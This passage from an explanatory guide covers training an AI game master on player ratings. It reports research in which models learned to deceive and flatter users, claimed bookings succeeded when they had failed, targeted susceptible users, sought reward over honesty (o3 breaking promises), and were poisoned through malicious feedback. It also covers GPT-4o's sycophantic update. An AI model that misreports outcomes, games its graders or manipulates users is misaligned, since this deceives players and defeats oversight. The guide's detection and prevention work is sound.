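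Some of these people may have had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the exchange was identical. They classified 25 as answers from people with no real preference and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. Only four looked like confusion about the task. The classification is a judgement about what people were thinking, but it suggests a simple change to a game's rating screen. A player with no view about a routine door should be able to skip the question without losing a reward.

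In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the gap in scores may be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores everything near 100 has little room to vary. Still, a studio shouldn't assume that its players' careless ratings are equally likely to be too high or too low.

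### When slips depend on the situation

Uniform slips make good and bad rulings harder to tell apart. Slips that are more common in some situations than in others can reverse their order. Suppose 90% of players approve of how the model runs fights, but they rate in a hurry and flip 30% of their ratings. They approve of 75% of what happens in quiet scenes, where they flip only 5%:

- Fights: 0.90 × 0.4 + 0.30 = 66% thumbs-up
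- Quiet scenes: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 72.5% thumbs-up

A storyteller trained on these ratings would learn to avoid the fights that players prefer. Collecting more ratings would not correct this error and would make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

A reward model can also learn a false preference when players' slips depend on some feature of the text, such as its length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests training methods on comparisons with labels flipped according to response length, which makes shorter responses falsely appear better. In a game, players on phones could press thumbs-down by accident while scrolling through long narration. The model would then learn to write less, although nobody had objected to the length.

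### Correcting many ratings with a few trusted ones

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction for single ratings whose error rates vary from one response to the next. For each response, μ is the chance that a true thumbs-up is recorded as a thumbs-down, and ν is the chance of the reverse. Noisy ratings alone generally aren't enough to determine these rates, because a ruling with 60% thumbs-up might be a good one with many errors or a middling one with few. The method therefore needs a small set of trusted ratings, which could come from experts or from asking several people about the same response.

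A small neural network first estimates μ and ν for each response. The method then converts the recorded rating *r*, which is 1 or 0, into an estimate of the true one:

r̂ = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, a thumbs-up counts as 1.5 and a thumbs-down as about −0.17. No player could give either rating, but the average is correct. If everyone truly approves, 70% of the ratings count as 1.5 and 30% as −0.17, which averages to 1.

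Training adjusts the network until the converted ratings match the trusted ratings of similar responses. Optimal transport measures how well they match by finding the pairing between the two sets of rated responses with the smallest total mismatch. A pair's mismatch is larger when the two ratings differ or the two texts are far apart in meaning.

The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. Write ℓ₁ for the ordinary loss if the rating were a thumbs-up and ℓ₀ for the loss if it were a thumbs-down. The corrected losses are

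[(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν) after a recorded thumbs-up

[(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν) after a recorded thumbs-down

On average, the subtracted terms cancel the effect of the flipped ratings, provided the estimates of μ and ν are right and add up to less than 1.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest at rates that varied by response. The scores below are R² on clean test data, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

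| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Assuming a single error rate lost nearly half the benefit on HelpSteer and more than half on the other two datasets. A policy with 8 billion weights also did better on a safety test, scoring 0.794 when trained with the corrected reward model and 0.665 without the correction. CleanRM had the lowest squared error throughout, though some competitors had a lower average absolute error.

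However, Pan and colleagues generated the flipped labels from another reward model's predictions, so the pattern of errors may have been easier for a network to learn than real players' mistakes would be. Trusted ratings also cost money. If 5% of ratings had to be trusted, a game with 20,000 ratings would need about 1,000 trusted ones, five times the 200 graded rulings suggested earlier.

If an experienced game master supplied the trusted ratings, the method could in principle also correct for outcome favourability by treating approval of a wrong ruling as an error. In the earlier invented example, players approved of 90% of correct rulings that helped them and 70% of wrong ones, so μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.7. The correction would then divide by 1 − μ − ν = 0.2, which multiplies the random variation in each rating by five, and the studio would need roughly 25 times as many ratings.

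For pairs, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the same idea to DPO. Let L be the usual DPO loss for a recorded choice and L′ the loss if the choice were reversed. Their version trains on

[(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

The robust DPO loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean data. The error in the trained policy's weights is provably at most on the order of 1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n), where *d* is the number of weights and *n* the number of pairs. Reaching a given level of performance therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as it would with clean data, the same factor of 2.8 at *e* = 0.2. In a test that trained a small model to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the choices flipped, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88 and the robust version reached 0.99, equal to training on clean data.

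The guarantee assumes a simplified kind of policy, a starting model that already covers the relevant options, and a single known flip rate for all pairs. In practice, developers have to find that rate by trial and error. The guarantee also covers only random flips, although *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives bounds for a limited number of deliberate ones.

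### How much of the disagreement is error

These corrections assume that each decision has one true rating. Pan and colleagues illustrate their method with two reasonable replies, one practical and one sympathetic. They treat the practical reply as the true preference and choices of the sympathetic one as noise. If a studio took its trusted ratings from staff who enjoy danger, the same method would treat the ratings of players who want comfort as errors and correct them.

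Estimates of the error rate depend heavily on this assumption. *PORT* (2026) cites research that finds labelling errors in 20–40% of annotations in common preference datasets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a very different conclusion in *Diverging Preferences*, which examined why annotators disagreed. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, and more than 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as response length, response complexity, or requests with more than one reasonable reading. Clearer instructions can reduce genuine errors, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out, but they can't remove differences in what people prefer.

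Zhang and colleagues' explanation seems more likely to hold in a game, at least for storytelling. Their categories included differences in aesthetic taste, which accounted for part of the disagreement even among ordinary chatbot requests, and whether a beloved companion should die is far more a matter of taste than whether a recipe should use headings. The 75% isn't precise, though, because the categories came from reading small samples and several causes could apply to one disagreement.

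### What pooling does when players want different games

Suppose a bridge scene can end with a rescue or with the bridge collapsing. Most players mildly prefer the rescue, but some came for danger and find rescues dull. These invented figures show how much each group enjoys the two endings, from 0 to 1:

| | Rescue | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of players, who like comfort | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 30% of players, who like danger | 0.1 | 0.9 |
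| Average | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The collapse gives players more enjoyment on average. But if the game shows both endings and asks players to choose, 70% pick the rescue. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to those choices scores the rescue higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the policy starts at 50–50, training with β = 0.1 raises the rescue's probability to 99.98%, so players who like danger almost never see the bridge fall.

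Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why this happens. They define hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the data the reward model receives. Here, the hidden context is whether a player likes danger. They prove that standard training on comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average probability that people prefer an option to the alternatives. The score reflects how many people prefer an option but not how strongly they prefer it.

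The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

With more than two options, the winner may not be the majority's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Under Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, red beats blue by 7 points to 6, although most people rank blue first. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), favouring consensus options in this way can produce models that feel like "the safe average". A storyteller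 trained this way might make a bridge wobble but never let it fall.

Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches average enjoyment when people's individual differences behave like the same random variation for every option. This condition may come close to holding for two wordings of one ruling, but it doesn't for endings that divide players into groups.

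The theorem applies to comparisons, and thumbs ratings of single endings behave differently. A reward model fitted to thumbs learns the share of players who approve of each ending, which depends on how demanding the players are. If players press thumbs-up for anything above 0.4, everyone approves of the collapse and only 70% approve of the rescue. If they require 0.55, the rescue wins by 70% to 30%. The same tastes can produce opposite results, and the ratings don't show which standard players used. Star ratings would keep more information about how strongly players feel. Fitting them by least squares would recover the averages in the table, but only if players used the scale in the same way.

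Changing the training method helps only partly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far the average enjoyment from a trained policy can fall below the best achievable. They assume that people sometimes choose the option they like less, and do so more often when they like the two almost equally. If each user gives one comparison, some loss is unavoidable in the worst case. Even if players choosing between a perfect ending and a worthless one pick the perfect one 99.3% of the time, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average.

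Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, reaches that limit. The worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad when choices are reliable, and can be much worse when training also has to keep the policy close to the starting model. These worst cases don't predict how a typical game will turn out. Nash learning would still favor the rescue over the collapsing bridge, because the rescue wins 70% of its head-to-head comparisons.

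Detecting a division is easier than resolving it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects people's choices. On a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the text could explain a 0.53 share of the variation, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 when they trained on each kind of judgment separately. Ordinary reward models don't reveal such divisions. Zhang and colleagues found that these models scored contested pairs about as decisively as pairs that annotators agreed on, even when trained on every annotator's answer.

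Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the low end of each range as the reward, which made the reward model less likely to score harmful answers above harmless ones. Copying this in a game is risky because character deaths divide players, so a storyteller trained to avoid low scores would probably avoid deaths.

### Choosing between separate games and a shared standard

Once a studio knows its players disagree, it can offer difficulty settings, give the model information about each player's type, adapt to individuals, or hold everyone to one published standard.

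| Response | Cost in data | Consistency at a shared table |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty settings | Separate ratings for each setting | High, if the table agrees on one setting |
| Model conditioned on player type | One pool of ratings, with enough from the smallest group | Low, unless the game has a rule for mixed tables |
| Per-player adaptation | Many ratings from every player | Lowest |
| Published standard | A few hundred expert grades | Highest |

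Difficulty settings let the developer record some of the hidden context, but dividing the data too finely leaves too few ratings for each model. If only 10% of players choose the deadly setting, collecting a given number of ratings from them will take ten times as long as collecting that number from all players. Players also have trouble adjusting separate models. AI Dungeon warns that instructions such as "nonviolent" don't always stop Wayfarer Small 2 from introducing conflict, because its training focused exclusively on challenge. Someone who wants a mostly gentle story with one terrifying chapter may not be well served by a model trained for either extreme.

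Conditioning a single model on player type uses the data more efficiently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, adapt Nash learning to groups that can overlap, such as new players and players who like danger. The number of comparisons their method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it doubles each time the smallest group's share of players halves.

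They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. On average, the worst-served group got about 93% of the enjoyment it would have got from the best single choice for that group, compared with 78% under ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than running a story, and the method needs group membership to predict what people like. It also sets probabilities separately for each person. If two players who like danger and two who like comfort cross the same bridge, the method gives them different probabilities of a collapse, but the bridge has to either collapse for all four or hold for all four.

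A single player usually gives too few ratings for the AI to adapt to them. A player who rates 2% of 1,000 decisions gives 20 ratings, but detecting even a 20-point difference in approval between two options takes about 100 ratings of each. Cobot, which had a separate learner for each user, met the same limit. Before personalising, a studio should also check that a player's answers are stable and that players understand the question in the same way. If one player uses thumbs-down for broken rules and another uses it for boring prose, the two may not differ in taste, and Ghafouri and colleagues would advise fixing the question.

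A published standard needs the least data because experts can apply it without knowing who is playing. It also lets players predict how the game will treat them. Players who dislike the standard are worse off, and more ratings from them won't change it unless the studio decides to change it.

For rulings, that drawback is worth accepting because players at one table should face the same rules. Harshness is better handled by a setting that the players choose together. Individual adaptation is safest where it affects nobody else, such as in the narration length on one player's screen.

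Consequences are harder to assign because what happens to one character can affect the whole party. A game could require a 12 from everyone but let each player decide beforehand whether failure can kill their character or only injure them. Both kinds of player could then play at one table under the same rule. But the party would soon learn to send the character who can't die across the bridge first, so the injuries would need to be serious enough to make that a real choice.

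## When the model learns to win ratings instead of deciding well

A reward model only estimates what players would approve of, and players' approval is only a rough guide to good decisions. During training, the storyteller can learn to exploit both inaccuracies. Predicted ratings may rise while players like the game less, or real ratings may rise because the storyteller has started reporting failed rolls as successes. Collecting more ratings makes the predictions more accurate, but it doesn't fix the false reports, because players who can't see the dice will still approve of them.

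### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far predicted quality differs from true quality. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's score as the true quality. They used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

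Simple formulas fitted the true score *R*, measured from the starting model. Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one:

R = d(a − bd) when the model writes many answers and keeps the one with the best score

R = d(a − b ln d) under reinforcement learning

The number *a* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *b* sets how fast the reward model's mistakes cancel the improvement. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, drops to 0.8 at d = 4 and is zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still held at 60,000.

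Part of the shortfall comes from selection. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, the top-scoring ruling will usually owe some of its score to a lucky error. When quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the real share of the apparent gain is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

so half the gain is real if the two vary equally. This effect alone would slow the improvement without reversing it. For quality to fall, something else has to go wrong, most likely that the reward model is scoring outputs unlike any it learned from. A reward model fitted to logs in which villains rarely surrender could badly overrate a storyteller whose villains always do.

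Some other results matter to a small studio. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times made no difference, while four times as much new data helped substantially. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model. It acted much like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

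*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the effect of the amount of data. Its theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of ln M and K is smaller sets the limit. When the data set the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 29%. The allowed divergence should also grow with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence, not ten times as much.

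Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons followed this pattern closely. For the smallest reward model, growth in line with ln M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The labels again came from a large reward model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the formula is a guide to how slowly returns grow but can't be used directly as a setting.

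A studio that uses KTO to avoid building a reward model still has to watch for the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws* cites work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly. A studio can't find the peak from a reward model's score because the score is still rising at that point, as Meta found with the twelfth version of its role-play characters. To find it, a studio can save several versions during a training run, have an experienced game master grade their rulings on the same situations, and keep the version with the best grades.

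### Simulated users who approved of false bookings

Gao and colleagues assumed that the stand-in's approval was worth having. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users approve of the wrong things. Their experiments are simulations, with language models playing the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used four settings:

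| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

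In each round, the latest version of the model talked to simulated users, and another model scored the conversations from the user's point of view. The top sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on both groups with KTO. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had shown almost none of it outside the advice setting.

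The booking setting is closest to a game. The user couldn't see the tool's error message and tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. At other times it carried on as though it had never tried to book, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A storyteller could misreport a roll in the same way when only the game master can see the dice.

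In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tried a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Describing the susceptible users as gullible might have made them too easy to identify. A follow-up used equal numbers of susceptible and other users, distinguished only by a favourite colour, red or blue, and the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to identify users from the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

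Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Training often had no effect on the model's scores, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. Benchmarks contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect the model's outputs on the kind of conversations used in training. For a game, those come from its own log.

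Neither remedy tested was reliable. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and discard harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the overtly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

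These results show what training can produce, but they don't measure how often it would happen with real people. The booking tool failed every time, and the simulated users in the advice setting had good experiences after making harmful choices, which raised their later ratings. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over longer ones was too unstable to show whether the problem gets worse.

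Williams and colleagues also found the effect in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion weights. They cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real annotators about factual and programming questions. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026. The evidence from stronger models comes from a commercial release and from experiments with a different method.

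### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

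According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought the thumbs had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It did not publish a test that isolates their effect, so the episode is much stronger evidence about testing than about thumbs. Meta's experiment with hearts gives stronger evidence of a rating's effect than this episode does, because only the weight on hearts differed between versions.

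Before release, the update generally scored well on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not looking specifically for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

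OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among its A/B test measures. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on at least the first of these, whether or not its answers have improved. A game studio that trains on thumbs ratings and then compares them in a live trial would be testing the model on the same measure it was trained to improve. The trial can show that players approve of the new game master, but the studio needs graded rulings to find out whether it follows the rules.

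Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

In its fuller account, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or personality, even when the A/B results were good. OpenAI made these promises a week after the release, so they don't show whether the changes worked. For a game, long-term satisfaction may be a better target than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on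 one ruling, but players who stay for months can still prefer a referee that cheats in their favour.

OpenAI also found that memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it did so in general. A storyteller that remembers what a player enjoyed last week carries a similar risk. It can use the memory to bring back a favourite character, but also to work out which failures the player will not forgive.

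### Models that consider what the grader wants

In the cases so far, a model could have learned flattery without any representation of ratings, because training made flattering answers more probable. A model can also learn to represent whatever scores its outputs, called the grader, and adjust its decisions to score well. This is called reward-seeking. A storyteller might soften a fall out of bad habit, because soft landings usually went well in training. If it softens the fall because it expects this player to rate it, it is seeking reward, and it may behave differently when it expects no rating.

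A model that serves its users is hard to tell apart from one that serves its grader when the same behavior satisfies both. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about those preferences. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader prefers, the grader's preferences are influencing the model more than the users' are.

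The documents were necessary because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test and give the answer the tester appears to want. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

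Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader. This trend was mostly specific to graders, since the balance changed comparatively little when the documents set users against company leadership or an invented European law.

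One test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents that described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after reading documents that described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so the main change was the fall to 9%. This suggests that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded.

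The results cover programming tasks and a model without the safety training that a released product would get, and they may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. A studio therefore can't tell from these results whether the model it licenses has this tendency.

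A model can also be wrong about what its grader wants. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a safety test but concludes that the grader wants it to follow every instruction, when it should refuse dangerous ones. Similarly, a game master could conclude that players reward mercy and show it even to players who chose the deadly mode.

### What this means for training on varied games

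The usual remedy for a narrow bad habit is to train on more varied examples. A storyteller that has learned to collapse a rope bridge in every session will lose the habit if half its training takes place in courtrooms and space stations. More varied training may not remove reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly guesses the grader's preferences scores well in every setting, so training does not penalise it.

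Varied training could even encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be.

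Suppose, for example, that a studio trains one model on a dungeon adventure, a courtroom drama and a romance, and players rate all three with a thumbs up or down. Learning when crossing a chasm should require a roll improves the model's ratings only in the dungeon, while learning to guess what the player will approve of improves them in all three games, so all of the training strengthens that skill.

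This is a hypothesis from a toy model, which is not enough reason to cancel a second game. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test such arguments. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Until now, most discussion of these pressures has been qualitative.

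A short KTO run on a few thousand thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings is tiny compared with o3's training, so a studio is probably more likely to inherit reward-seeking from its starting model than to create it. Adding more games is worthwhile for other reasons, but it shouldn't count as a safeguard. It would help more to hide from the game master whether a player, session or ruling will be rated, and to test whether its rulings change when it has that information.

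### Looking for these failures in the game's log

The failures below are inferred from chatbots and programming models, not from games. Each has a check that compares the game master's actions with facts in the log. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute for these checks. When Williams and colleagues let their trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

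#### Hiding a failed roll

A player needs 12 or higher on a twenty-sided die to land safely and rolls 4, but the storyteller describes a safe landing. As with the false booking, the player is pleased with the false result and presses thumbs-up.

If software rolls the dice and stores the results, a script can compare each roll with a label that marks the narrated outcome as a success or failure. A second model can supply the labels, and a person can check a sample of them. The script should also compare the narration with the game state, because a storyteller may describe a ten-metre fall but leave the character's health unchanged.

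If the language model reports its own dice rolls, there is no independent record to check them against, but the totals can still help show whether the rolls are fair. A target of 12 should succeed 45% of the time, so 1,000 such rolls should produce about 450 successes, give or take 31. A count of 520 would mean that something other than chance is affecting the results.

The model could also report the dice rolls truthfully but lower the target. Lowering it from 12 to 9 raises the chance of success from 45% to 60%. To catch this, the studio can run the same logged situations through the old and new versions and compare the targets they set. Better still, the game can roll the dice itself and show the player both the target and the result, so the model can't misreport a roll.

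#### Steering towards easy scenes

A game master could avoid unpopular rulings by talking players out of risky attempts, much as Cursor's model asked questions instead of making risky edits. Grading the rulings won't reveal this, because the attempts that the player abandoned never produced one. The log has to record what the player first tried to do, before the game master replied. These invented figures show the difference that makes:

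| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Risky attempts by players | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts that reached a ruling | 940 | 630 |
| Attempts dropped after the game master's reply | 60 | 370 |
| Rulings graded correct | 94% | 96% |

The rulings look slightly better, but players now abandon six times as many attempts. Some warnings are useful, so a person should read a sample of the abandoned attempts before calling this a fault.

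The storyteller can also stop offering danger in the first place. To check for this, the studio can take 500 points in the log where a new scene began, have both versions continue from each, and count the scenes that contain a threat. A drop from 40% to 30% would be too large to attribute to chance. The comparison should stay within one difficulty mode, because players moving to the gentle mode would lower the share of threatening scenes in live play even if the model hadn't changed.

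#### Flattering the player

In this case, the model rules correctly, but its narration calls every plan brilliant. Praise is part of a good story, so the number of compliments is little evidence of a problem by itself. The praise is a problem if it no longer depends on what the player did.

An experienced game master can grade a sample of players' plans as strong or weak without seeing the narration. The studio then calculates how often the narration praised each kind. If an old version praised 40% of strong plans and 10% of weak ones, and the new version praises 80% and 75%, the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 5, and players can barely use praise to tell a strong plan from a weak one. The game master needs to judge the plan rather than its result, because a foolish leap can succeed on a lucky roll.

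#### Saving generosity for players who rate

Failures that affect few players are the hardest to see in an average. Suppose 2% of players give most of the thumbs-up, and the game master wrongly spares their characters in 60% of the situations that should hurt them, compared with 5% for everyone else. The overall rate is then 6.1%, barely above the 5% it would be if the game master treated everyone alike. If these players take part in 2% of rulings, a random sample of 200 would include only about four of theirs. The studio should draw a separate sample from its most frequent raters.

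The samples may differ because people who rate often also play differently, so a swap test is more convincing. The studio takes logged situations in which the character should come to harm and reruns each one with another player's profile and history, leaving the character and the scene unchanged. Because the model's rulings are partly random, the studio also needs to rerun each situation with the original profile. If rulings change more often with the swapped profile than with the original, the model is responding to who is playing.

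Removing players' rating history from the model's input is sensible but may not be enough. In the experiment with favourite colours, an irrelevant detail was sufficient. A player's name, writing style or usual playing hours could have the same effect. The reruns should also keep the exact format of live play, so that the model has no obvious sign that it is being tested.

The studio should run all of these checks on each new version, because suppressing one failure can produce another, as the filter did in the booking setting. If the studio starts penalising false reports of successful rolls, it should then check how many risky attempts still reach a ruling.

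## Players who rate strategically or maliciously

A player whose character dies in the chasm may know that the ruling was fair and press thumbs-down anyway, hoping that the next version of the game master will be more lenient. Unlike someone who is honestly biased by a dislike of losing or who presses the wrong button, this player gives a false rating in order to change the model, and can adapt if the studio tries to correct for it.

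### Reasons to give a false rating

| Motive | What the player does | Likely sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Softer rulings in future | Rejects every ruling that hurts their character, however fair | Ratings that follow the outcome almost perfectly |
| Hurting rivals | Rejects rulings that help another class or faction | Complaints about archers from players who never play one |
| Protest | Rejects everything after a price rise or an unpopular update | A sudden burst from established accounts |
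| Mischief | Rewards bad decisions and rejects good ones | Ratings that contradict expert grades |
| Planting content | Rewards narration that contains a slogan, an advert or a false claim | Approval concentrated on the same unusual words |

The signs in the last column are guesses, since apparently no one has published a study of them in a game. Different motives call for different responses. A player who wants softer rulings has no reason to lie if lying doesn't work, but a prankster may enjoy lying anyway. Protesters may be sincere about the price rise, but their ratings give no information about the ruling on the chasm.

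*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that raters become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their ratings. Players who compare notes on a forum would probably work out the main points of a studio's method even if the studio kept it secret.

### When a few players can change the result

Suppose 200 players each honestly rate a type of ruling once, and 120 of the ratings (60%) are positive. A group then adds 50 negative ratings, and the approval rate falls to 120/250, or 48%. If those 50 ratings came from five accounts and the studio counts each account once, the rate is 120/205, or about 58.5%. If they came from 50 accounts, counting each account once makes no difference.

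The same group would have much less effect if more players had rated the ruling. It takes 41 false thumbs-down to push this ruling below 50%, but 401 if 2,000 players have rated it honestly. Few players rate anything, and a studio that divides its ratings by type of ruling and difficulty mode may have only a few dozen in some categories.

Personalisation also gives one player more power. When a model adapts to a single player, that player can mostly spoil only their own game, but in a shared game the other players are affected too. Cobot's most active trainer was apparently sincere, but someone who wanted to annoy everyone else in the room could have trained it just as effectively.

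Coordination is harder to judge. A forum post that asks people to reject a ruling may attract players who have never seen the ruling, or it may remind players who honestly dislike it to rate it, and the log could look much the same in both cases.

### Planting content through ordinary feedback

The clearest evidence that one user could change a model for everyone comes from a simulation at MIT. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) assumed a user who could only type prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They mixed this user's feedback with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and used it to fine-tune Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. In the main tests, they trained the model with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of which were malicious.

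| Planted content | Chosen in two-option questions, before | After | Produced in open-ended answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| An insecure way of writing code | – | 53% | 60% |

The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. In the financial test, about 100 were enough for a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples. Cobot's most active trainer rated well over 100 actions, so one determined player could plausibly supply that many. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a studio that checked only such scores would have missed the problem.

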